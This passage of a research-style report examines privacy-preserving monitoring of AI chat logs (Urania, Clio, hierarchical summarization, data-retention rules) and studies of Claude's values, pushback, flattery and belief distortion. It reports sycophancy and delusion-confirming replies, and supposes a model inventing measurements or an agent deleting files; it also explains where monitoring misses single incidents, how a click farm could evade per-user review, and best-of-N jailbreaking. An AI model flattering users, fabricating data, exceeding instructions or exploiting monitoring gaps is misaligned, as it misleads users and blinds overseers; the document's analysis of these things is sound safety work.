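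The judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality. Urania won 64% of the comparisons even when it found only 8% of the topics, and when the judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the baseline filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues think human readers might notice this loss of detail more than the judge did.

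They also tested for leaks by running both systems on 100 artificial conversations, with one sensitive conversation included in half of the 200 runs. They then used a simple detector to predict from the summaries whether a run had included the sensitive conversation. It scored 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the baseline, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 100 runs of each kind, these scores have a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance.

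### Larger datasets and more specific questions

The amount of noise needed to hide one conversation doesn't grow with the dataset, so a large study can use a much smaller ε. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the chance of any output by only about 4%. Random sampling probably helped, because any given conversation was unlikely to be in the study.

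The study still produced about 800 clusters, some with titles as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". The average cluster had about 2,600 conversations, and the researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 50. Strong privacy can therefore coexist with detailed results, at least for activities that thousands of people share.

The study has a larger gap for safety purposes, since it covers what users asked for but not what Gemini produced. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also note that the privacy rules prevented them from checking the model's classifications against the conversations.

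Two other systems from 2026 are closer to answering directed questions. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with the questions an analyst wants answered and has a model work out which attributes to record. It builds categories for each attribute, sorts the conversations into them, and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On WildChat, with ε at 1, 5 and 10, an AI agent using only SHIP's output answered 53% to 63% of factual questions correctly, compared with 6% to 7% using Urania's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test suited SHIP, because Urania is meant for open-ended exploration and isn't given the questions in advance.

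Rare categories in the data can fall below SHIP's privacy threshold, so a model proposes additional categories from general knowledge. For example, it might propose "assistant claims to have run tests" even if only ten conversations fit.

The second system, from Razeghi's *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), takes concepts chosen before the analysis and measures each one across the whole dataset. If flattery were one of these concepts, the system would combine the scattered cases from the earlier example into a single number. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and reviews, not on conversations with an assistant.

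### Urania against CLIOPATRA

Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on a deliberately vulnerable version of Urania, whose keyword list was the list of diseases the patient might have. The table shows how often the attacker was right when they gave an answer:

| Models running the system | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |
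| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |

Urania's noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, and the attacker couldn't distinguish it from a real one.

The mathematical guarantee provides almost none of the protection in this experiment. At an ε of 25, it allows one conversation to multiply the chance of an output by up to 72 billion. A description with a one-in-72-billion chance of naming the patient's disease without the patient's conversation could be certain to name it with that conversation included. At an ε of 50, the factor is about 5 followed by 21 zeros. The noise happened to disrupt this attack, but a better one might get around it, and the existing attack already did with Qwen at an ε of 50.

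Annamalai and colleagues say that such large values of ε would probably be inadequate in practice and that they chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor. A small ε would give much stronger protection. A random guess among the 47 diseases in their database would match the patient's about 2% of the time. If Urania had the same chance of naming the right disease without the patient's conversation, then including the conversation at an ε of 1 could raise that chance to at most about 6%.

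### Why a single event stays hidden

The same limit applies if the conversation contains a threat from the model instead of a diagnosis. Suppose a developer wants a differentially private system to raise an alert if its assistant ever threatens a user, and the system raises a false alert in 1% of runs when there is no threat. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, one threatening conversation could raise the chance of an alert to at most:

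*2.718 × 1% ≈ 2.7%*

The system would miss a single threat at least 97% of the time. A more accurate model for reading the conversations wouldn't help, because the inequality applies to the whole procedure.

Accepting more false alerts doesn't help much either, because the inequality also limits the chance of no alert. A system that catches a single threat 90% of the time produces no alert in 10% of the runs that include the threat. It can then produce no alert in at most 27% of the runs without the threat, so at least 73% of those runs would produce a false alert.

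Differential privacy with a small ε necessarily prevents an output from reliably revealing that a threat occurred in a single conversation. Such an output would also reveal something about that conversation, which the definition forbids.

### Why repeated patterns can appear

For m conversations that contain threats, the inequality applies once for each conversation removed. Ignoring δ, this gives:

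*Pr[alert with all m] ≤ e^(mε) × Pr[alert with none]*

The limit loosens quickly as m grows, but it only says what is possible. Whether an alert actually appears depends on the system. A simple one could count the threats, add noise from a *Laplace distribution* (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak), and raise an alert if the result exceeds 3.9. With an ε of 1, this gives a 1% chance of a false alert, assuming the system identifies threats perfectly:

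| Conversations with threats | Highest chance of an alert that ε = 1 allows | Chance with the noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Ten threats are enough to make an alert nearly certain, even in a dataset of a million conversations and if the ten have nothing else in common. In Urania, they would also have to be in the same cluster and share a keyword on the list, which is much less likely.

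For a single directed question, then, differential privacy hinders detection very little, and far less than a classifier's errors do. The privacy noise in this example has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations, while the roughly 1,000 false flags in the earlier deception example would vary by about 32 from sample to sample by chance.

Differential privacy hinders detection more when analysts ask many questions about the same conversations, because the questions have to share the privacy budget. If 100 questions divided an ε of 1 equally, each count would have noise with a standard deviation of about 141. Anthropic's figure of roughly five election-rule violations in 250,000 conversations would be too small to distinguish from that noise. Investigators usually ask follow-up questions, and under a fixed budget each one makes some answer less precise.

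### Protecting a conversation or a user

Urania and the Gemini study that used it protect each conversation separately. Someone with many conversations has less protection, because ε adds up across them. Even with an ε of 0.04 per conversation, a person with 200 conversations has a combined ε of 8, which allows the chance of a revealing output to rise from 0.01% to about 30%. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem.

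Razeghi's system can protect a user's entire history. It adds up a user's contributions to the results, scales the total down if it exceeds a fixed cap, and adds enough noise to hide a contribution as large as the cap. The two datasets in the definition then differ by all of one user's records instead of one conversation.

The choice matters when a model repeatedly mistreats the same person. In the earlier example, Claude invents measurements for one researcher in 200 conversations. If the system protects individual conversations, the noisy count of invented measurements would rise by 200, which is easy to see when the noise is about 1.4. Staff would know something was wrong, but they couldn't tell from the count whether it had happened to one person or to 200. Tucker-Ray and colleagues mention a similar limitation in their data, which doesn't show whether two conversations came from the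 same user.

If the system protects users and caps each user's contribution at 1, the researcher's 200 conversations together add at most 1 to the count. With an ε of 1, the chance of an alert is again 2.7%, the same as if the model had invented a measurement once. Raising the cap to 10 would let the researcher add 10 to the count, but the system would need ten times as much noise, so the chance would still be 2.7%. The same failure spread over 200 users would remain easy to detect with a cap of 1.

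Protecting users rather than individual conversations also makes monitoring over time less accurate. Each week brings new conversations, so a system that protects conversations can use its full privacy budget every week. But many users return from week to week, so a system that protects users has to divide its budget across all the weeks it covers. With an ε of 1 for a whole year, the noise in each weekly count would have a standard deviation of about 74. Over that year, the 200 invented measurements would average only about four a week, even if each happened to a different person.

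## Safety investigations without the privacy layers

The privacy claims and tests described so far concern the version of Clio that Anthropic uses for research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the aggregation threshold and the privacy auditor, and authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Short descriptions of Clio tend to leave this out, although Tamkin and colleagues state it plainly in their paper.

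Anthropic needs these *account-linked runs* because it has to identify an account before it can suspend it. A minimum cluster size would also hide an operation that used only a handful of accounts. Tamkin and colleagues mention turning off only two of the four privacy layers, so the models presumably still have instructions to leave private details out of summaries and titles, though those instructions matter much less once staff can open the conversations.

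### Who can look and who decides

Only a small number of authorized employees can see the results of an account-linked run. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team, which enforces Anthropic's usage policy, review it in a secure environment. They have permission to read flagged conversations. Clio's "traces" feature opens representative conversations from a cluster, but other employees can use it only on data that isn't sensitive, such as WildChat.

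People make the enforcement decisions. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic does not "currently" take automated action against accounts based solely on Clio's clusters. Such automation would be risky because Clio misplaces 3% of conversations. If software banned every account in a cluster of 1,000 conversations, each from a different account, about 30 people could lose access because of a sorting error.

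Software that banned accounts based on a cluster plus another signal, such as a classifier's flag, wouldn't violate the policy. Anthropic could also change the policy.

### What the 2024 investigations found

Anthropic removed a spam network in 2024 after noticing that many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Any shop owner might make such a request, but these accounts appeared in the same cluster, and staff who investigated them concluded that they were coordinated.

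Clio also found a large cluster of sexually explicit role-play in which many accounts used the same complex prompt structure. Each conversation broke Anthropic's rules against explicit content, but the company doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because the shared structure showed they were working together.

In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. A reseller's customers can ask about anything, so a single conversation of theirs would probably look like anyone else's. Tamkin and colleagues don't explain what made the traffic suspicious apart from its volume.

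Several of these operations varied their wording or format enough to evade software that searches for matching strings. Clio grouped them anyway because it compares meanings.

The aggregation threshold probably wouldn't have hidden the spam or role-play clusters, since both were large and involved many accounts. In those cases, Anthropic needed to link the clusters to the accounts. The resellers used only "several" accounts, so a threshold might well have hidden them.

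Anthropic analyzed computer use as a precaution after releasing an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Tamkin and colleagues report that the Trust and Safety team used the results to refine its safety measures and act against accounts. They don't describe any of the clusters, so readers can't judge what clustering added.

Many clusters from the runs before the 2024 US elections were harmless, such as one about explaining the US political system. Others led to further Clio runs, some manual reading and, in some cases, the removal of accounts. Most of the removed activity was ordinary campaigning, which a reader could recognize from one conversation, so the clusters were probably most useful for showing staff where to look among many legitimate political discussions.

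All five investigations, as published, are about misuse. The computer-use run was the best opportunity to study misbehavior by the model, because a model that controls a computer can do things its user never asked for. But the paper mentions only action against users.

Account-linked runs could also help staff investigate misbehavior by Claude. With the threshold off, the cluster of 200 conversations in which Claude invents one researcher's measurements would remain, and staff could open the conversations and read Claude's replies. But the cluster's title would probably refer only to help with a lab notebook, so staff would still need a reason to look.

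### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers by comparing their flags with Clio's concern scores for each cluster. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, which squares to about 0.5, so each measure accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other.

Clusters with many flags but low concern scores pointed to false alarms. Besides Dungeons & Dragons statistics, the classifiers had flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal information and the rules prohibit using Claude to target or track people. They had also flagged requests for help choosing a profile picture and harmless programming questions related to security.

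Clusters with high concern scores but few flags pointed to missed violations. Besides translations of explicit text, Tamkin and colleagues give two examples:

| Cluster title | Share flagged by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content | 60% |
| Engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes | 31% |

Some of the 69% of conversations in the role-play cluster that the classifiers didn't flag may have been within the rules, since fiction can have sensitive themes without being explicit. So the figure doesn't measure the share of violations that the classifiers missed. Claude may also have refused some of the requests, which would make a missing flag less serious.

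A bigger problem is that Tamkin and colleagues treated a Claude model's concern scores as the correct answers. Their evidence was that the model and human reviewers ranked 200 conversations in a similar order, but two raters can agree on the order and still disagree about where violations begin. Comparing the scores with the classifiers' results also can't reveal harmful content that both the model and the classifiers rated harmless, because those clusters would show no disagreement.

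The comparison is still useful for finding errors. Staff can check a suspected false alarm about résumés by reading a few examples, even if the scores are imperfect. But the comparison doesn't measure how often Claude itself behaves badly, because the scores mostly reflect the subject of the conversation.

### Summaries of summaries

Clio compares conversations across many users. Anthropic developed a second method to detect harm that builds up over one user's conversations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes this method and gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a *click farm*, which generates fake clicks on advertisements to collect money from advertisers.

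The method has four steps:

1. A model summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's output. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, and the summary has a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and any real-world outcomes.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions.
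3. The model assigns the pattern to a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its prompt. It can also flag serious harms that the prompt doesn't mention.
4. A person reads the reports with worrying ratings. If the reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts before deciding whether to warn or ban the user.

If one user has 400 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the total is 40 million tokens, far too many for a model to read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total only 120,000 tokens, so a model could read all 400 together. It could then notice that the user keeps sending Claude to different websites to click on advertisements, whereas a tester would probably keep returning to the same few pages.

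This only works if the first summaries include the right details. If they described only a user asking the assistant to click a button and left out the advertisement, the second model could not find the pattern. Such details can identify people and businesses, and Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as access to the original text.

Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of computer-use interactions with the originals. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The reports on whole patterns are harder to check. Anthropic measured how well the harm ratings matched its reviewers' decisions but didn't publish the figures. The reviewers read the original prompts only when a report already looked suspicious, so a harmful pattern that the report omitted would have gone unnoticed and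 wouldn't have counted as a miss.

The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, even though its prompt hadn't listed such attempts. Apart from conduct by known testers, the worst Sumers and colleagues report was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They also note that Claude regularly refused actions that would break the rules.

A click farm could avoid this monitoring by making one click from each of 400 accounts, because the second model usually reads one user's summaries at a time. Clio might catch that operation by clustering the 400 similar requests. Anthropic uses both methods for this reason.

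Hierarchical summarization is better suited to finding misbehavior than Clio's request summaries, because it records what happened as well as what the user wanted. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) might go slightly beyond its instructions in each of 50 sessions, perhaps by opening a folder it didn't need. Each summary might mention only a trivial slip, but a model given all 50 could detect the pattern. However, the prompt would have to cover the agent's conduct, and the 2025 system's prompt was about harmful use.

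By November 2026, Anthropic was monitoring some business customers' agents for both problems. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new system looks across multiple requests to detect deliberate misuse and agents that do more than the user intended. In its September announcement of the system, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic describes software that analyzes "a rolling window of traffic" but doesn't say whether the software works from summaries.

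### Conversations Anthropic can't analyze

The results in the Clio paper come only from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, not from the Team and Enterprise plans or from use through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Safety runs cover more traffic, including some that reaches Anthropic directly through the API, but the company doesn't publish those results.

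Even safety runs could not include some traffic. Under a *zero data retention* contract, Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's prompts and responses. Its classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but no record remains to summarize, cluster or compare with later requests. This is a serious gap for research on misbehavior, because businesses probably give agents some of the most consequential tasks.

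On June 9, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the gap by requiring customers who use its most capable models to let it or their cloud provider store prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. As of November, *Covered Models* lists six such models, three versions each of Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Older models are still available with zero data retention, and nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

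One reason for the rule is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A classifier that looks at one request at a time could miss a pattern that is obvious from the whole series. Attackers can also spread espionage and extortion campaigns over many requests.

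By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged interactions for up to two years.

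Many businesses objected, especially those in regulated industries. In September, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could temporarily use the covered Fable models with zero data retention while it built an alternative. That reopened part of the gap. The alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on November 23.

### Who gets the alert and who can read the data

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still requires 30 days of storage, but the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the stored data. If the software finds a possible problem, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic can't read the conversations that triggered it.

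| Arrangement | Where the data is | Who gets alerts about patterns across requests | Who at Anthropic can read conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic | A few approved reviewers |
| Customer-held storage | In the customer's cloud account | The customer and Anthropic | No one |
| Zero data retention | Not stored | No one | No one |

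The alert to the customer, called a Safety Case, includes the category of harm and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. But according to Exame, the customer's staff can't directly read the encrypted safety records in their own storage. Neither article explains how the team reads the transcripts, though perhaps it uses the ID numbers to find the conversations in other logs.

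The arrangement makes misbehavior awkward to study. Suppose an agent at a bank deletes files it was supposed to leave alone. Anthropic is in the best position to fix the model, but only the bank can read what happened, and it may not want to describe its files in detail. Anthropic would also have to rely on customers to identify false alarms, so it couldn't infer how often its agents misbehave from the number of alerts.

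Exame reports that the beta applies to requests through Anthropic's Messages API but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or Claude Managed Agents sessions.

### The civil-liberties objection

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse a tool like Clio in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties. They also mention that outside experts they consulted raised the question of government access to data. They discuss these concerns only briefly. In account-linked runs, an analyst who can find the accounts behind a spam campaign could also use the system to find the accounts of people who discuss abortion, immigration or a planned strike, just by changing the question.

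The election runs show how much lawful speech such an investigation can collect. The screener kept anything even loosely political. At the rates Anthropic reported for September 2026, an account-linked run with a screener that broad would process nearly 2,900 political conversations for each request that broke the election rules. Staff would read very few of them, but all of them would be in a dataset that authorized employees could trace to accounts.

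Storing more data adds to the concern because it increases what a government can demand from a company. Forrester's 2026 analysis of the new models, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, describes "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" as "now adjacent concepts".

Anthropic replies in the Clio paper that it limits who can see the results, how much data Clio collects and how long the company keeps that data. Tamkin and colleagues add that they met with civil society groups and made changes in response. They argue that disclosing the system is better than running it in secret and that its safety benefits justify using it. The spam case supports the second claim, because reading conversations one at a time would not have exposed that network.

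These safeguards are reasonable, but most of them depend on Anthropic following its own rules. In the research version, the threshold and the auditor limit what even a curious employee can learn, and account-linked runs remove both. The unalterable access log is a stronger protection because it would leave evidence of snooping. But Anthropic describes that log for the data it retains from business customers, and the Clio paper mentions no equivalent for runs on consumer accounts. Even with a perfect log of who opened which conversation, people could still question whether Anthropic should have searched for that kind of conversation.

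## What the studies have found about how models behave

Anthropic's published safety investigations looked for people misusing Claude. In 2025 and 2026, its researchers also used the research version of Clio to study how Claude itself behaves. Some of their questions were open-ended, such as which values Claude expresses, and others were about a single behavior, such as flattery.

### Values in Claude's answers

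In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied which values shape Claude's answers, without starting from a list of values. They took 700,000 conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between February 18 and 25, 2025, about 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model removed the conversations that mainly called for facts, such as the capital of France. That left 308,210 in which Claude had to use judgment, for example to plan a trip or give career advice.

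A second model read each of these and either listed the values that the assistant's messages "actively express or demonstrate", in one to four words each, or answered "none". If a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the answer might be "personal agency".

The study found 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These values are unsurprising in an assistant and provide little evidence about misbehavior.

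The rare values were more useful for safety. A few were undesirable, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Each of these appeared in less than 0.16% of the conversations, and most in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations. Huang and colleagues compared the values with the tasks users had set and found that the undesirable ones had particular tasks in common. Claude's training discourages such values, so their appearance suggested that some users had found a *jailbreak*, a way past the model's safeguards. The researchers referred the possible jailbreaks to Anthropic's safety teams but didn't report how many turned out to be real.

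The method could find about 30 cases among 308,210 conversations because the facet described the assistant's side and software could count the facet's short labels across all topics.

Even a minimum of 50 conversations per value would have hidden most of the undesirable values. Huang and colleagues describe a lower minimum, which removed only values that "one or a few conversations have". A low minimum is easier to justify for a value label such as "dominance" than for a cluster description, because the label reveals very little about any user.

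Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and judged the lists of Claude's values accurate in 98.8% of cases. They could see the model's answer while judging, which makes agreement more likely than if they had written their own lists and compared them afterward. The researchers also didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another.

The reviewers noticed that the model sometimes attributed the values in a text to its writer. When a user asked for a prayer, the model might list "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values. The problem was worse for practical writing, such as marketing copy, than for fiction. Still, some cases of "dominance" could have come from an unpleasant character in a legitimate story.

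Huang and colleagues also examined how Claude responded to the values users expressed. Claude supported them in 42.7% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, mostly when people wanted harmful, explicit or unethical content. In a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is healthy responsiveness or a form of flattery, and it can't be determined from their labels. If "authenticity" is the label for both the user and Claude, Claude may have given honest advice about being oneself or repeated what the user wanted to hear.

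The privacy rules also limited the researchers to relating two attributes at a time, because Clio gave them totals without the attributes of individual conversations. To compare the user's values, Claude's values and the type of response together, they had to sort another 1.5 million conversations by response type and run the analysis separately on each group.

### How often Claude pushes back

In its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic asked a narrower question, whether Claude had pushed back. It started with a random sample of 4,459,238 Free and Pro conversations from a period beginning on April 6, then selected those in which people came to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, such as counseling, coaching, relationship advice, or companionship. These made up 2.9% of the sample, or about 129,000 conversations, according to a summary of *How People Use Claude for Support,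 Advice, and Companionship* (2025).

Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the coaching and counseling conversations, usually to protect the user's well-being. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often pushback was called for. Someone preparing for a job interview may give Claude nothing to disagree with. If Claude didn't object to another user's plan to stop taking their medication, that would be a serious failure, but both conversations would count equally as having no pushback.

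The measurement was also fairly imprecise, since the error rate in Anthropic's validation (about 10%) was at least as high as the rate of pushback.

Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that longer counseling or coaching conversations "occasionally morph into companionship", even though the person hadn't come for that. A yes-or-no label for a whole conversation can't show when the change began or whether Claude encouraged it.

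### Flattery in personal guidance

A year later, Anthropic directly studied *sycophancy*, which includes flattery and excessive agreement. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts with a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, reduced to about 639,000 by keeping only unique users. Of these, a classifier identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. The "roughly 6%" in Anthropic's summary is their share of the 639,000.

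Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the guidance conversations for flattery, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found flattery in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations and about 1,130 of the roughly 3,400 flattering ones. Outside that topic, the rate of flattery was about 7%. In typical failures, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

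Anthropic suggests that pushback from users helps explain why Claude was flattering in 25% of conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, and Claude was flattering in 18% of conversations with pushback but only 9% of those without it. But if pushback had the same effect in every topic, the extra pushback about relationships would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point. Pushback may have a larger effect when the topic is relationships, but even if Claude had flattered every user who pushed back, the rate would not reach 25% from those conversations alone. Hearing only one side of a story, which Anthropic also mentions, is probably a larger part of the problem.

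The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Rates of 18% and 9% imply an overall rate of about 10%, but the post gives the overall rate as 9%, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

Staff checked a small number of the grades on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, but the post gives no accuracy figure. False alarms probably don't explain the 25% rate for relationships, because they would add only a few percentage points. They could account for a larger share of the 7% rate for other topics. The transcripts couldn't show whether Claude's flattery changed anyone's decision.

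Anthropic used the findings to train its next models. It identified how people pushed back before Claude gave in, and used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. During training, Claude produced two responses to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them.

To test the new models, Anthropic took real conversations from the feedback data in which older models had been flattering. It gave part of each conversation to the new model as if that model had written the earlier replies, then graded what it wrote next. Models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, so this makes flattery harder to avoid. In the test conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was flattering about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also flattered less often on other topics.

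In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models. The test, like the training, also relied on an automated grader. A model can learn what a grader rewards without becoming much more honest, and comparing the results with human judgments would help rule that out. Still, this is the clearest published case in which counting a behavior in private conversations led to a specific change in training.

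### Conversations that may distort beliefs, values or actions

The most detailed study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examines a broader harm. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. In the paper's example, someone who loves a forest but is short of time has an AI write their public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express what the person thinks, their action doesn't reflect their values.

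Privacy shaped this definition from the start. The researchers could analyze only single conversations, so they couldn't follow one user for months to see whether that person gradually lost control of their life. A transcript also rarely reveals what somebody values most deeply or what they did after closing the chat. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, using three scales:

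| Level | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | The AI helps users clarify their own values | Users stay in charge, or the task is technical or minor |
| Mild | The AI is flattering or lets small factual errors pass | Users occasionally ask for the AI's opinion on values | Users ask for input, mostly on minor decisions |
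| Moderate | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Users regularly let the AI decide what is right or wrong | Users hand over some significant decisions |
| Severe | The AI confirms delusions or provides fabricated information | Users systematically leave moral judgment to the AI | Users hand over many decisions in different areas of life |

Only the scale for beliefs clearly measures misbehavior by the model. The other two depend heavily on what the user does. A conversation in which someone asks Claude to write every message to a new partner could score high on the scale for actions even if Claude writes exactly what they requested.

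The instructions for the beliefs scale are long and fairly strict. A single confident answer can count as moderate if the stakes are high, such as when the AI agrees that a neighbor is spying on someone through their television. Definite claims about what another person secretly thinks or feels also count. Role-play and failed tasks, such as incorrect code, don't count.

The analysis had four stages:

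1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened 1,499,397 random Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. It discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation on the three scales. It also rated four *amplifying factors* that might make harm more likely, which were treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.
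3. If a conversation reached the moderate or severe level, Opus looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret.
4. Opus described the relevant behavior, and Clio grouped the descriptions into clusters.

### How common it was

The percentages below come from the paper, and the last column converts them into approximate numbers of conversations:

| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in the sample |
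|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.33% | 5,000 |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The clusters of moderate and severe cases contain 7,200 conversations for beliefs, 7,883 for value judgments and 13,172 for actions, each between 0.5% and 0.9% of the sample. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports that milder forms occur in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations.

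Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that the chatbot would behave like Claude and attract similar users, but the researchers expect the rate to vary substantially between providers.

The risk depended strongly on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level on at least one scale, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

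In one cluster of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Claude treated ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof, with replies like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users often asked whether they were crazy and then built larger theories on each confirmation. In another cluster, Claude wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. The quotations are illustrative because the privacy rules didn't allow verbatim ones.

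Claude distorted beliefs most often by agreeing with what users already thought, and rarely by making things up. Sharma and colleagues found this by having Opus 4.5 read the 132 cluster descriptions, note the mechanisms each one mentioned, and count every conversation in the cluster toward those mechanisms. If a description mentioned flattery but a quarter of the conversations in the cluster had none, the flattery count would be too high, and readers could not tell from the published results.

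The clusters were small, averaging about 55 conversations each. They could still be specific because Opus had already separated the worrying conversations from the rest and described what the assistant did.

Clustering also exposed a fault in one of the questions that a percentage alone would have hidden. Opus was supposed to identify users who treated the AI as an authority over them. But the second most common arrangement among the clusters of flagged conversations was the reverse, with users making Claude address them as "Master". Opus had detected a hierarchy but sometimes misidentified who held the authority.

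### How accurate the ratings were

One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74.3% of the time and came within one level 96.3% of the time. The main text emphasizes the second figure, but that standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The sample of 50 is also weak evidence of how often false alarms occur in ordinary traffic, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately included many severe cases, and all the conversations were in English and came from users who had given feedback. In the main study, about 1,140 of the 110,233 screened conversations received the severe rating for beliefs. A false positive rate of about 1% at that stage could account for all of them, and the validation was far too small to rule that out.

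Some errors would instead lower the measured rates. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, the screener discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

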